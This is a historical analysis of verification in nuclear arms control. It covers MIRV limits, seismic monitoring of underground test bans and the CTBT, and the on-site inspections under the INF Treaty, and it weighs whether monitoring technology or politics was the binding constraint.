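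Kieninger finds that Johnson and Rusk, then secretary of state, seemed willing to support a MIRV ban in 1968 but did not mention it in preparing for the talks, to avoid provoking the military. The Joint Chiefs approved the American position only after the first MIRV test. The instructions still left room for a ban, because negotiators had to refer to Washington any Soviet proposal to stop MIRVs. Raymond Garthoff, who worked on the preparations, later argued that Johnson and Rusk would have been prepared to propose a complete ban if the invasion of Czechoslovakia had not prevented the talks.

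After 1972 the Soviets' determination to catch up became the main obstacle. Kissinger (1973), in *Memorandum From the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs*, gave Nixon three options for limiting MIRVs:

- Both sides would stop all MIRVs. The Soviets would have none, and the United States would give up its planned Trident submarine missile.
- Both sides would ban MIRVs on heavy ICBMs and put them on equal numbers of light ones.
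- The Soviets would have no MIRVs on ICBMs, but would keep their lead in the number of missiles. The United States would keep its advantage in MIRVs.

In May 1973 Kissinger proposed to the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, that both sides freeze tests of MIRVs on land-based missiles. Brezhnev flatly rejected the proposal. That August, Kissinger privately called the American position "so cynical that I'm embarrassed to put it forward". In March 1974, Brezhnev insisted on equal limits. His refusals show that the Soviet Union would not accept a permanent American advantage, but they are poor evidence of how it would have responded to an equal ban in 1969, which nobody had offered.

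Verification was not the binding constraint in 1970. Nixon would have wanted to deploy MIRVs even if American satellites had been able to see inside every Soviet silo. The limits of monitoring made delay more damaging, because each successful test programme removed an option that politicians could not easily get back.

### Counting types instead of warheads

In November 1974 Brezhnev and President Ford agreed in Vladivostok that each side could have up to 1,320 launchers for missiles with MIRVs. The limit raised the old verification problem again, because a satellite could count silos but could not tell which missiles in them had several warheads.

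The SALT II treaty of 1979 solved it with a counting rule. Once a country had tested a type of missile with MIRVs, every launcher for that type counted towards the limit, whatever the missile inside it carried. If a country had 300 missiles of one type and had put MIRVs on only 100, all 300 would still count. The other side would not need to look inside any of them, because it would have seen the tests. SALT II also banned encrypting telemetry when doing so would impede verification, which was close to what Duckett and Packard had argued roughly ten years earlier.

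The basic idea was available in 1970, when American analysts already knew that they could see tests but not deployed warheads. The rule would have been somewhat difficult to apply, because the two sides would have had to agree on whether the three-warhead SS-9 counted. But negotiators could have dealt with this by counting any missile tested with more than one warhead, as the 1969 panel had proposed for a test ban.

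The rule was less useful for the agreements discussed in 1970, which would have banned MIRVs altogether, because the United States would have had to give up every type of missile it had tested with them. A ceiling above zero would have avoided this, but it would have limited the one weapon in which the United States was ahead, when the Soviet Union had none to give up. By the later 1970s the Soviet Union was adding about 500 warheads a year to its ICBMs, which gave the United States a reason to want a ceiling.

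## 1974 to 2026: underground test limits after detection improved

Better seismology did not quickly lead to a ban on underground tests. In July 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit each underground test to 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. A treaty banning all nuclear tests took another 22 years and has still not entered into force.

### A limit of 150 kilotons

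In 1974, the Soviet Union was pressing for a comprehensive test ban. Edward Ifft, the deputy head of the American delegation, recalls in *The Threshold Test Ban Treaty* that the United States resisted one because it was concerned about verification and the reliability of its weapons. Negotiators in Moscow wrote the threshold treaty in five weeks, in time for President Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev to sign it at a summit.

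The needs of the American weapons programme probably determined the 150-kiloton limit. The director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency recommended 75 kilotons, and Nixon proposed 100 when he reached Moscow. Henry Kissinger then raised the figure after learning that the defense secretary, James Schlesinger, insisted on at least 150. Gregory van der Vink and Christopher Paine point out in *The Politics of Verification* (1993) that seismic stations outside the Soviet Union could have monitored any of the three limits. The limit also took effect only in 1976, which left almost two years for larger tests. The director of the Livermore laboratory later testified that the United States had used those tests to get the data it needed for its MX and Trident II warheads.

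A companion treaty of 1976 applied the same limit to explosions for civil purposes such as digging canals. Nobody could establish an explosion's purpose from outside, so negotiators classified explosions by location and counted any inside a declared weapons test site as a weapons test. For large groups of civil explosions, the Soviet Union accepted on-site inspections, which Khrushchev had refused altogether in 1963. Neither side used the inspection provisions, because both lost interest in such projects.

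### The same magnitude, two yields

Any explosion near 150 kilotons is easy to detect and recognise, but its yield was hard to measure precisely enough to tell 150 kilotons from 200. The American formula for converting magnitude into yield came mostly from explosions in Nevada, so it overestimated the yields of Soviet tests. The same yield produces a larger magnitude at the Soviet sites, mainly because the upper mantle under Nevada is unusually hot and weakens P-waves.

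American scientists had seen this effect on their own territory. In 1965 they exploded an 80-kiloton bomb called Longshot under an Alaskan island, and the Nevada formula gave a yield of 300 kilotons.

Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests*, give the Nevada formula for large explosions as

log₁₀ Y = 1.25m − 4.95

where *m* is the P-wave magnitude and *Y* the yield in kilotons. The largest Soviet tests in the years after 1976 reached a magnitude of about 6.2. Putting 6.2 into the formula gives log₁₀ Y = 7.75 − 4.95 = 2.80, or about 630 kilotons, more than four times the limit. To correct for geology, an analyst first subtracts the difference in magnitude between the two sites, known as the bias:

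| Bias subtracted | Corrected magnitude | Estimated yield |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.20 | 630 kilotons |
| 0.20, the US government's figure from 1977 | 6.00 | 355 kilotons |
| 0.35, the best fit for the Soviet Arctic test site | 5.85 | 230 kilotons |
| 0.45, Evernden and Marsh's figure for eastern Kazakhstan | 5.75 | 175 kilotons |

An error of 0.1 in the bias changes the estimated yield by about a third. Evernden and Marsh estimated the bias at 0.45 in two independent ways. First, surface waves, which are much less sensitive than P-waves to heat in the mantle, implied yields three to four times smaller than uncorrected P-waves did. Second, P-waves travel more slowly through hot rock, so their arrival times at a station near the Soviet site showed how much weakening to expect.

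Even the largest correction leaves these tests slightly above 150 kilotons. The formula may be a little inaccurate, or a few tests may have exceeded the limit. The two governments had agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations.

### Accusations and a rising standard

To correct the bias, the threshold treaty required each side to give the other the true yields of some past tests at each site, so that both could calibrate their formulas. But the exchange would happen only when the treaty was ratified. President Carter withdrew it from the Senate because he wanted a comprehensive ban and thought a fight over a minor treaty would get in the way. The two sides observed the limit anyway, but did not exchange the data until 1988.

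The US Air Force began reporting Soviet tests well above 150 kilotons. Its scientific review panel agreed in 1977 that the estimates needed a correction, but recommended one only about half as large as the data suggested. The panel wanted to be fairly sure of not missing a violation, but its caution created a greater chance of finding violations that had not happened. From 1981 to 1990, the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations.

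The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* argued that the Carter administration had adopted the correction to bring Soviet tests into compliance on paper and avoid confronting Moscow. This is hard to believe, because the Longshot explosion had shown the need for a correction nine years before the treaty was signed. British seismologists also produced lower estimates, and Ifft writes that the Americans eventually accepted them as more accurate. He adds that, as far as he knows, it is still unclear whether the Soviets ever exceeded the limit.

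Both governments had always known that the measurements were rough. In the 1970s American experts put the uncertainty of their estimates at a factor of two, so a 150-kiloton test would nearly always register between 75 and 300 kilotons. The Nixon and Ford administrations judged this adequate because repeated tests above the limit would show up and a single one would gain the Soviets little. In 1987 a Defense Department witness told Congress that a test measured at 150 kilotons might have been 300, and that the treaty therefore could not be verified as it stood.

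Van der Vink and Paine reply that a 300-kiloton test would have less than one chance in 40 of registering at 150 kilotons or below, and an equal chance of registering above 600. No government could plan to cheat on those odds. Their argument is strongest for random errors, because a mistaken bias correction would shift every estimate in the same direction. Exchanging data would have removed that problem.

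The test limit was the same in 1987 as in 1974, and monitoring had improved, so a stricter verification standard looks like reluctance. A Defense Department witness defended the standard by pointing out that most Soviet missile warheads had yields of around 500 kilotons by the 1980s, much smaller than before, and arguing that this made secret tests of 300 to 450 kilotons more useful. Van der Vink and Paine think large tests had become less important, because designers had learned to predict the yield of a full-sized weapon from a smaller explosion.

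### Seismometers or cables

In August 1985 the Soviet Union stopped testing and offered to make the halt permanent if the United States joined. The Reagan administration declined. In May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, made its own agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences and set up three temporary seismic stations around the test site in Kazakhstan. The Office of Technology Assessment's 1988 study for Congress, *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties*, includes a recording that clearly shows a 10-ton chemical explosion 255 kilometres away.

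A private group had obtained access that American governments had wanted since 1958. In 1987, members of Congress proposed that the US Geological Survey install 12 more seismic stations, and the Soviets seemed willing. The White House rejected the proposal, while a Pentagon official complained that seismologists had no hard data from Soviet territory.

President Reagan wanted a method called CORRTEX instead. Technicians drill a second hole about ten metres from the bomb and lower an electrical cable into it. The shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up, and instruments record how fast it shortens over a few thousandths of a second. A bigger bomb drives a faster shock wave, so the rate gives the yield. The administration expected CORRTEX to be accurate to within a factor of 1.3 for tests above 50 kilotons in familiar kinds of rock. But the cable must be placed carefully, because near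 150 kilotons an error of one metre in the distance between bomb and cable changes the result by about 50 kilotons.

The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that well-calibrated seismic stations would do about as well. Combining measurements from several kinds of seismic wave is one way to improve their estimates. If three independent measurements are each uncertain by a factor of two, the combined estimate is uncertain by a factor of only 2^(1/√3), or about 1.5.

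The two governments tested the cables in the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988. Soviet scientists attended an American test in Nevada on 17 August, and American scientists measured a Soviet one in Kazakhstan on 14 September. The American cables in Nevada reportedly measured 155 to 163 kilotons, which was above the legal limit, but the excess was within CORRTEX's margin of error and so did not prove a violation. The Soviet news agency TASS announced that distant Soviet seismometers had measured 140 kilotons, within the limit. Ifft reports that both sides came away more confident that they could verify the treaty.

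New protocols allowed each side to use cables to measure tests above 50 kilotons, send inspectors to tests above 35, and collect data from three seismic stations in the other country. The treaty entered into force on 11 December 1990. The Soviet Union had already carried out its last test by then, so the United States never measured another Soviet test.

### Whether the technical case was a pretext

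CORRTEX needs a hole beside the bomb, so the host has to announce the test and invite the monitors. It can help check a 150-kiloton limit but cannot detect a secret test under a complete ban. Van der Vink and Paine argue that this limitation was part of its appeal to opponents of a test ban, who they say exaggerated the errors of seismology and put years of negotiation into a method that could not lead to a ban. The agencies that judged whether a treaty was verifiable also wanted to continue testing.

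Both authors had an interest in the dispute. Paine worked for the group that installed the stations in Kazakhstan, and van der Vink had directed the Office of Technology Assessment study they cite, so it is not independent support. Their strongest support comes from Frank Gaffney, who opposed a test ban. He wrote soon after leaving the Pentagon that officials trying to slow a ban regarded CORRTEX's limitations "as virtues", because time spent on CORRTEX could not be spent on a ban.

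The case that verification technology was the binding constraint is much stronger for small explosions. The Office of Technology Assessment found in 1988 that the United States could monitor tests above 10 kilotons with high confidence from outside the Soviet Union. Most experts thought that stations inside the country and strict rules on chemical explosions would lower this threshold to about 5 kilotons. Below 1 or 2 kilotons, a tester could muffle an explosion in a large cavity in many kinds of rock, and there was no convincing evidence that anyone could reliably tell the result from a small earthquake or a mining blast. A government could therefore sincerely doubt that it could verify a complete ban, but this doubt does not explain why the United States rejected a 10-kiloton limit, which it could have monitored and which would have stopped most of the larger tests.

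### A network before there was a treaty

In 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva set up a Group of Scientific Experts to work out how countries could pool their seismic data to monitor a nuclear test ban. The group held international trials in 1984 and 1991 and began a third in 1995. National stations sent their measurements to shared data centres, which combined them into a single list of events. The third trial ran while diplomats were negotiating the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT), and its prototype data centre near Washington became the model for the one the treaty set up.

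The foreword to *Unfinished Business* (Johnson 2009) credits the group with preparing the ground for the negotiations. The negotiations took less than three years, from January 1994 to September 1996, and the early work on monitoring probably helped. But the group had existed for more than 17 years before the talks began. During that time, the Cold War ended and governments stopped testing without any new means of checking on each other. The Soviet Union declared a moratorium in October 1991, France followed in April 1992, and that September the US Congress voted to suspend American tests and end them after 1996 unless another country was still testing.

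The CTBT bans all nuclear explosions, however small, and the governments that signed it knew that no network could verify a limit of zero. The Office of Technology Assessment had argued in 1988 that such a ban could still be adequately verifiable if the treaty's benefits outweighed the harm from undetected tests. After an ambiguous event, a member can request an inspection of up to 1,000 square kilometres, which at least 30 of the 51 states on the treaty's executive council must approve.

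The conference in Geneva could not reach the consensus it needed to adopt the treaty, so supporters took it to the UN General Assembly, which approved it on 10 September 1996 (IPPNW, *30 years later*, 2026). The treaty enters into force only when 44 named countries have ratified it, and nine have not.

### What the monitoring system can detect

The treaty's monitoring system has been operating provisionally for years. As of 17 February 2026, 307 of its 337 planned facilities were certified, according to the organisation that runs it (CTBTO, 2026). Some record seismic waves, and others record sound under water or very low-frequency sound in the air. The rest collect or analyse radioactive particles and gases. The system can identify explosions of about 500 tons or more. Its designers had aimed for 1 kiloton, and the network that experts proposed in 1958 was meant to identify explosions of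 5 kilotons.

The International Monitoring System has detected all six of North Korea's declared tests. The first, in October 2006, was small, probably 500 to 700 tons, and less than 60 per cent of the stations were sending data, but more than 20 of them still detected it. Seismic waves gave the time and place but could not prove that the explosion was nuclear. *The Case for U.S. Ratification of the CTBT* explains that analysts used weather models to predict that radioactive xenon gas would reach a station in northern Canada between 22 and 27 October, and the station measured it as predicted. North Korea was not trying to hide its tests, however, so they are weaker evidence of how well the system would detect a carefully hidden one.

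### The Senate's vote in 1999

The United States signed the CTBT in 1996, but the Senate rejected it in October 1999, with 48 votes in favour and 51 against. Ratification needed 67. Corden describes hurried hearings and only three days of debate. Senators asked whether the United States could maintain its weapons without testing them, whether the United States would detect cheating, and what the treaty was worth.

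Opponents of the treaty combined doubts about verification with concerns about the American arsenal. *The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (Spring 1999), a Heritage Foundation paper published days before the vote, argued first that the arsenal could not remain safe and reliable without tests. It also argued that nobody could verify a ban on the smallest explosions, and that Russia or China could veto any punishment in the UN Security Council. Paul Robinson, the director of the Sandia weapons laboratory, linked these concerns when he told senators that the United States would be at "an intolerable disadvantage" if it conducted no nuclear explosions while others tested just below the level of detection.

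In 1997 American officials had suspected a Russian test after a seismic event near the Arctic test site. The alarm was false, and the Federation of American Scientists blames the CIA for promoting it. Senators could reasonably take the episode as a sign that small seismic events would make verification difficult.

Perfect monitoring would have met Robinson's objection, but it would not have persuaded a senator who believed that American warheads needed testing whatever other countries did. Nobody can say exactly how many of the 51 held that view. Later events suggest that better monitoring alone was not enough. The monitoring system has grown a great deal since 1999, but the Senate has not voted on the treaty again. In 2007 Senator Jon Kyl and 36 colleagues, more than the third of the Senate needed to block a treaty, signed a letter objecting to a statement in favour of ratification.

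### New accusations

Russia ratified the CTBT in 2000 and withdrew its ratification in November 2023. President Vladimir Putin said the aim was to match the United States, which had signed the treaty but never ratified it, so the withdrawal had nothing to do with the quality of monitoring.

American officials have said since 2019 that Russia has probably carried out very low-yield nuclear tests. In October 2025 President Trump ordered the United States to start testing "on an equal basis" with other countries. *President Trump Is Correct About Adversary Nuclear Testing* (Schneider, 2025) defends the order and reports that, according to the chairman of the Senate intelligence committee, the CIA believes both Russia and China have conducted such tests. Both countries deny it (Lederer, 2026, *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*).

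Much of the public evidence that Schneider cites concerns hydronuclear experiments, in which a chain reaction starts but releases very little energy. A retired Russian general put the total yield of one series, conducted before the treaty, at the equivalent of 10 kilograms of TNT. Seismometers abroad are very unlikely to detect explosions that small. Larger secret tests would be more worrying: Schneider cites an estimate that tests of up to 500 tons, about the monitoring system's limit, would help designers study how a small amount of fusion fuel boosts a bomb's first stage.

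In February 2026 the United States accused China of conducting a nuclear test at 09:18 GMT on 22 June 2020, near its old test site at Lop Nur, and of using decoupling to hide its tests. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, in Arms Control Today, reports that a State Department official gave the magnitude as 2.75. By the formula for eastern Kazakhstan, the yield would be about 5 tons if the explosive was packed into rock, or roughly 400 tons if a cavity decoupled it by a factor of 70. These figures are very rough, because the formula comes from much larger explosions at another site, but they show how much the event's military importance depends on whether there was a cavity.

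The CTBTO replied that its stations had recorded two very small events 12 seconds apart, both far below 500 tons, and that nobody could confidently determine their cause from its data alone. In *The CTBT at 30* (2026), Arms Control Association director Daryl Kimball calls the data from other civilian networks inconclusive too. The United States is still working on making decoupled tests easier to spot. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) reports an experiment with ordinary explosives aimed at doing so.

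Inspectors could search the ground near Lop Nur for radioactive gas or signs of a cavity, but the treaty allows inspections only after it enters into force. The United States and China are among the nine countries that must still ratify it. Kimball suggests that the nuclear powers agree on voluntary checks at their test sites in the meantime. The CTBTO is still preparing for inspections, and Kommersant's *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям* (2026) reports that about 250 experts from more than 60 countries took part in a practice inspection in Namibia in November 2026.

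## 1980 to 1991: inspections under the INF Treaty

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to let inspectors live outside each other's missile plants while they were still arguing over how to measure underground nuclear tests. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which they signed on 8 December 1987, banned all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The United States had been proposing on-site inspections for more than 30 years, according to the American inspection agency's official history, *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty* (Harahan 1993). It is hard to say what finally made inspections acceptable, because the monitoring techniques, the Soviet leadership and the American demands all changed between 1983 and 1987.

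### Missiles that moved

The talks were mainly about the SS-20, a Soviet missile with three warheads that could reach targets across Western Europe. NATO decided in 1979 to respond with two new American missiles, the Pershing II and a ground-launched cruise missile. Brookings (2016) explains that NATO did this partly to gain leverage in negotiations. The Pershing II worried Moscow because it could hit the Soviet leadership after a very short flight.

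All these missiles travelled on mobile launchers, so they could not be counted by using satellites to count fixed silos, as under the SALT agreements. In a 1987 speech that Coe and Vaynman cite, Kenneth Adelman, the director of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, said that crews could move mobile launchers often and at night, and hide them far more easily. A launcher could also fire one missile and load another, so even a perfect count of launchers would not have shown how many missiles a country had.

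A ban on the whole class of missiles was easier to check than a limit on their number. Suppose a satellite has a one-in-ten chance of photographing any particular missile on a given day. If a treaty allows 100 missiles and a country has 120, analysts would expect to photograph about 12 instead of 10, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If the treaty allows none and the country has kept 20, the satellite has an 88 per cent chance of photographing at least one, and one clear photograph proves a violation.

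The real odds would be worse, because a cheater would keep banned missiles in storage. But missiles lose much of their value if crews cannot train with them and engineers cannot test them, and under a ban any sign of training or testing is evidence of cheating. Hidden weapons are more dangerous under a limit of zero, but that danger was less serious here than usual because both countries kept thousands of longer-range warheads that could hit the same targets.

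### The failed talks of 1981 to 1983

The ban began as an offer President Reagan made in November 1981, not as a solution to the verification problem. He would cancel the new NATO missiles if the Soviet Union scrapped its SS-20s and its older missiles of similar range. This "zero option" was simple, and it appealed to the many Western Europeans who opposed the new missiles. But it required Moscow to destroy missiles already in service in exchange for American ones not yet deployed. According to Vaynman, the early negotiators expected Moscow to reject it.

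In the summer of 1982 Paul Nitze, the chief American negotiator, worked out a private compromise with his Soviet counterpart, Yuli Kvitsinsky, during a walk in the woods near Geneva. It would have limited each side to the same small number of launchers in Europe and required the United States to give up the Pershing II. Neither government accepted it. In November 1983 the first American missiles reached Europe and the Soviet delegation walked out of the talks.

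Coe and Vaynman argue that disagreement over inspections blocked this first round. They say the United States wanted "anytime, anywhere" inspections, with access to almost any missile-related facility, and the Soviets believed that inspectors would look for the strengths and weaknesses of Soviet weapons. The Soviet fear was probably real. But most of Coe and Vaynman's evidence for American fears about inspection comes from articles and testimony from 1987 and 1988, years after the first round ended. The two governments also disagreed in 1983 about a more basic question, whether NATO should deploy any new missiles. Better inspections would not have resolved that disagreement, so verification was not the binding constraint on the first round.

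### Moscow accepts inspection

Talks resumed in 1985, the year Mikhail Gorbachev became the Soviet leader. At the end of that year the United States proposed a cap of 140 launchers in Europe for each side, according to the chronology in *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF Treaty)*. In January 1986 Gorbachev proposed eliminating all nuclear weapons by 2000, with early steps that included removing every American and Soviet INF missile in Europe.

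For a time the two sides planned to keep 100 warheads each on INF missiles outside Europe. Gorbachev gave these up in July 1987, which made the treaty much easier to verify. A permitted Soviet force in Asia would have needed launchers, spare missiles and trained crews, and any of these could have provided cover for a force larger than the treaty allowed.

Soviet leaders had begun to reconsider inspections a year earlier. In August 1986 Oleg Grinevsky, who handled talks on European security, told the Politburo that inspections would also let the Soviet Union learn about American forces. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the General Staff, objected that foreigners would discover how weak and disorganised Soviet divisions in Europe were and "see all that shame". British ministers had refused inspections in the 1930s out of a similar fear, but the Soviet politicians decided that embarrassing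 the army would not endanger the country, and outvoted Akhromeyev.

The next month the Soviet Union signed the Stockholm Document, an agreement among 35 countries that allowed inspections of large military exercises, which the host country could not refuse. In August 1987 American officers watched a Soviet exercise with 16,500 troops and 425 tanks.

By then Soviet negotiators were asking for more access than the Americans were. In April 1987, Gorbachev proposed highly intrusive inspections to George Shultz, the US secretary of state. Yuli Vorontsov, who led the Soviet delegation, pointed out that the American plan would send inspectors only to the gates of missile factories, while his own would let them inside. Coe and Vaynman think some of these offers were probably bluffs. But the papers of Vitalii Kataev, a senior arms control adviser, show that Soviet officials were privately discussing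 inspections of missile factories in 1986, which suggests they took the idea seriously.

### Washington retreats

American officials had little need to consider what Soviet inspectors might see in the United States while the Soviet Union was sure to refuse inspections, but they had to once a treaty looked likely. Inspectors with the right to go anywhere might learn about stealth technology, advanced radar and the industrial processes used to make weapons. Critics in the government called the American plan the "Fruit Loops" proposal, because it would have let Soviet inspectors into a breakfast cereal factory. The CIA reportedly wanted to drop on-site inspections altogether.

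Maynard Glitman, the chief American negotiator in the later talks, concluded that the United States had to ask for less than it had originally demanded. In his memoir he calls having to accept the same inspections at home "a very expensive trade off". The United States settled for inspections of declared sites and permanent monitoring of one plant on each side. The two sides were still disputing access less than a month before the signing, when the Americans were trying to keep some of their own sites off the list.

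The United States' actual standard for verification was lower than the one it had announced. It signed the treaty without the access to every suspicious building that it had originally demanded. Its officials understood that the Soviet Union would be able to hide some violations under the narrower rules, and they accepted that risk.

### What the inspectors did

The monitoring had six parts:

1. The two countries exchanged data on the numbers, locations and dimensions of their missiles and launchers.
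2. For 60 days from 1 July 1988, teams of ten inspectors made baseline visits to check this data. They could visit 130 Soviet sites in the Soviet Union, East Germany and Czechoslovakia, and 31 American sites in the United States and five Western European countries.
3. Inspectors watched each side destroy its missiles and launchers.
4. When a site had given up its missiles, inspectors made a closeout visit to confirm that none remained.
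5. Each side could also make short-notice inspections of declared and former sites. The treaty allowed 20 a year for the first three years, 15 a year for the next five and ten a year for the last five.
6. Up to 30 resident inspectors monitored the gates and fence of one plant in each country around the clock.

Escorts from the host country met every inspection team at an agreed airport and stayed with it throughout the visit. The treaty did not let inspectors search undeclared sites for hidden missiles, so each side still relied on satellites and other intelligence to find them. Each side could keep the nuclear warheads from the missiles it destroyed, so inspectors did not have to confirm that any warhead was real.

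By June 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles, of which 1,846 were Soviet, according to The Treaty Archive. The Soviet total included 654 SS-20s, and American inspectors saw the last of those destroyed that May. In the first full year, the treaty allowed the two countries to make more than 340 inspections, and the United States expected to make over 150 of them. By comparison, the 35 countries under the Stockholm Document made a total of five inspections in 1987. The American agency expected to need up to 400 people and more than $120 million a year.

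Inspections ended on 31 May 2001 (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, *Nuclear Verification's Holy Grail*), but the treaty lasted until 2019.

### Telling an SS-20 from an SS-25

American inspectors lived at Votkinsk, where a factory had assembled the SS-20. Soviet inspectors lived near Magna, Utah, where a plant had made rocket motors for the Pershing II. Their job was fairly simple. They inspected any vehicle carrying a missile stage, or any declared cargo more than 3.68 metres long and 1.02 metres in diameter, according to Harahan's history (Federation of American Scientists copy).

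Votkinsk was harder to monitor because the factory still made the SS-25, an intercontinental missile that the INF Treaty permitted. The SS-25 looked like the banned SS-20 from outside, and the two missiles had the same first stage. The Soviet Union could therefore have shipped new SS-20s as SS-25s. Inspectors could have checked by opening every canister, but they would have learned a great deal about a missile the treaty did not limit, and the United States would not have accepted that at its own factories either.

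Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, designed a system that checked vehicles in stages. *Nuclear Arms Control at Sandia* (DeLand 2015) describes light beams across the exit that measured each vehicle's outline. A vehicle too small to hold a banned missile could leave without further inspection. For larger loads, inspectors had a device to measure missile stages and an X-ray machine called CargoScan. The X-ray could show the dimensions of a missile's second stage inside its closed canister. Those dimensions differed between the SS-20 and the SS-25.

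The inspectors used a different device at former SS-20 bases, where they might find SS-25s. Warheads containing plutonium emit neutrons, and the SS-20, with three warheads, produces a different pattern from the SS-25, with one. By mapping the neutrons around a canister, inspectors could check that it did not hold an SS-20. Coe and Vaynman's appendix blurs the two methods by attributing the second-stage measurement to "radiation measurements".

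| | CargoScan | Neutron detector |
|---|---|---|
| Where inspectors used it | The factory gate at Votkinsk | Former SS-20 bases |
| What it measured | X-rays passing through the missile | Neutrons coming from the warheads |
| What differed | The dimensions of the second stage | Three warheads on the SS-20, one on the SS-25 |
| Did the missile need warheads? | No | Yes |

The neutron detector would have been useless at the factory because missiles left Votkinsk without their warheads. CargoScan was a large fixed installation, so inspectors could not carry it from base to base.

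Because CargoScan could have revealed more than the treaty required, the Soviets watched its development closely. They had to approve its technical documents, equipment and operating procedures, and later complained that its images covered several centimetres more of the missile than the rules allowed. In March 1990 the two sides disagreed about whether the machine was ready. Lifflander (2015), writing in The Moscow Times, describes how an intercontinental missile left the plant during the dispute, which he calls a rare low point in carrying out the treaty. The two sides then agreed on changes that met the Soviet concerns without making the scanner less useful for the treaty. According to Harahan's account, as reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, the scanner was in use on railcars by the end of March.

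By then, American inspectors had worked at Votkinsk for about 20 months without the X-ray. They could measure what left the factory and look inside a canister up to eight times a year. This was weaker evidence than a scan of every missile, but the factory's staff could not know in advance which canisters the inspectors would choose.

### What Sandia's early start bought

The Pentagon asked Sandia to study ways of monitoring a missile factory in late 1983, after the first round of talks had collapsed and more than a year before Gorbachev came to power. DeLand reports "great skepticism" that anyone would ever use the system. The rest of the timetable leaves some doubt about how much this early start achieved, although the date alone looks like a strong argument for developing verification technology before there is a treaty to verify.

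| Date | Monitoring equipment | Diplomacy |
|---|---|---|
| Late 1983 | Sandia begins its study | The first round of talks ends |
| 1985 | | Gorbachev takes power and talks resume |
| August–September 1986 | | The Politburo debates inspections, and the Soviet Union signs the Stockholm Document |
| Late 1986 | Sandia focuses on one design and starts a full-scale demonstration | |
| December 1987 | The neutron detector is unfinished | The two countries sign the treaty |
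| July 1988 | Inspectors begin work at Votkinsk without CargoScan | Baseline inspections begin |
| December 1989 | The neutron detector is finished by this date | The two countries sign a memorandum on inspection equipment and procedures |
| March 1990 | CargoScan begins work | |

The Office of Technology Assessment's *Verification Technologies* (1991), a study for Congress, says Sandia had three months to build the demonstration, while DeLand says six. Either is quick, and three years of study presumably helped. Sandia National Laboratories' *Verification of Arms Control Treaties* (1989) calls the demonstration site the prototype for the gate system in the Soviet Union. The site also let American experts show their Soviet counterparts in some detail what the equipment would do.

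The Office of Technology Assessment attributed the laboratories' quick response to modest long-term funding and their existing skills. But it found that policymakers had designed the inspection rules before asking researchers for equipment to carry them out. American agencies had funded little research on inspections before the talks because decades of Soviet refusals had made inspections seem hopeless. The Office thought that more research would have helped the negotiators.

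Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *The Significance of Strategic Foresight in Verification Technologies* is more positive about the value of preparation. It concludes that the methods were available when politics changed, and that preparation had an important effect, though "only after a period of latency". Livermore and Sandia both develop verification equipment, so they have an interest in showing that such work is useful. The conclusion is still plausible if "important" means that Washington had a practical alternative ready when it gave up on inspections anywhere at any time. An untested alternative would probably have been harder to win support for in 1987.

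There is little sign that the treaty depended on Sandia's early start. The two governments signed it before the neutron detector or CargoScan was ready, and the US Senate approved it in May 1988 by 93 votes to 5, as The Foreign Service Journal (2012) reports. If Sandia had begun two years later, the gate system would most likely have started later, and the bargaining over canisters might have been somewhat harder. The work also had value beyond this treaty. According to DeLand, monitoring at Votkinsk continued until 2010, and inspectors later used the radiation equipment under START and New START.

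### Why the treaty came in 1987

Coe and Vaynman's explanation is that both governments came to see the risks of inspection as mild. This fits the American side well. American officials took the danger to their secrets seriously but accepted inspections once the rules kept Soviet inspectors away from most sensitive sites. Much of that protection came from a list of the places inspectors could visit and a limit on the number of visits, and only the problem at Votkinsk called for a new instrument.

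Technology explains much less of the change in Moscow. The Politburo overruled Akhromeyev before Sandia had focused on a design, and no scanner could have hidden the state of the Soviet divisions he was worried about. Coe and Vaynman themselves attribute the Soviet change largely to a new assessment of what inspections would reveal. Eduard Shevardnadze, the foreign minister, later wrote that opposition to inspections had been mainly "an effort to hide our weaknesses and inadequacies". Inspections might even have helped Gorbachev by giving him more oversight of Soviet military industry. Memoirs by reformers tend to make the generals look bad, but the account of the 1986 Politburo meeting supports Shevardnadze's version.

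Wheeler, Baker and Considine (2016), in *Trust or verification?*, go further and treat accepting inspections as an act of trust. A government that lets a rival's inspectors in makes itself vulnerable, and they argue that Gorbachev accepted this risk because his view of the United States had changed. Coe and Vaynman's theory doesn't require such trust, since good enough monitoring would catch a cheater whatever each side thought of the other. The Soviet record fits both views, because Soviet politicians had become less afraid of the United States and had also decided that they had less to lose from being inspected.

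Gorbachev's willingness to give up the missiles is easier to establish. In January 1986, before the Politburo debated inspections, he offered to remove all of them from Europe. He later accepted a treaty under which the Soviet Union destroyed 1,000 more missiles than the United States. Savranskaya and Blanton's *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF* calls the agreement "hugely unequal" and describes it as all that the Soviets could save from their plan to abolish nuclear weapons, but says that Soviet leaders still thought it was in their interest. The Pershing II gave them a concrete reason to think so.

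Vaynman concludes in *Enemies in Agreement* that each side's doubts about the other probably helped to produce the treaty. In late 1986, Gorbachev's advisers were trying to interpret Reagan's falling popularity, the Iran–Contra scandal, and Republican losses in the midterm elections. On 10 September 1987, Reagan and his senior advisers met to go over the unresolved parts of the treaty. Verification was at the top of the list, and the officials argued about whether the new Soviet leaders really intended to cooperate.

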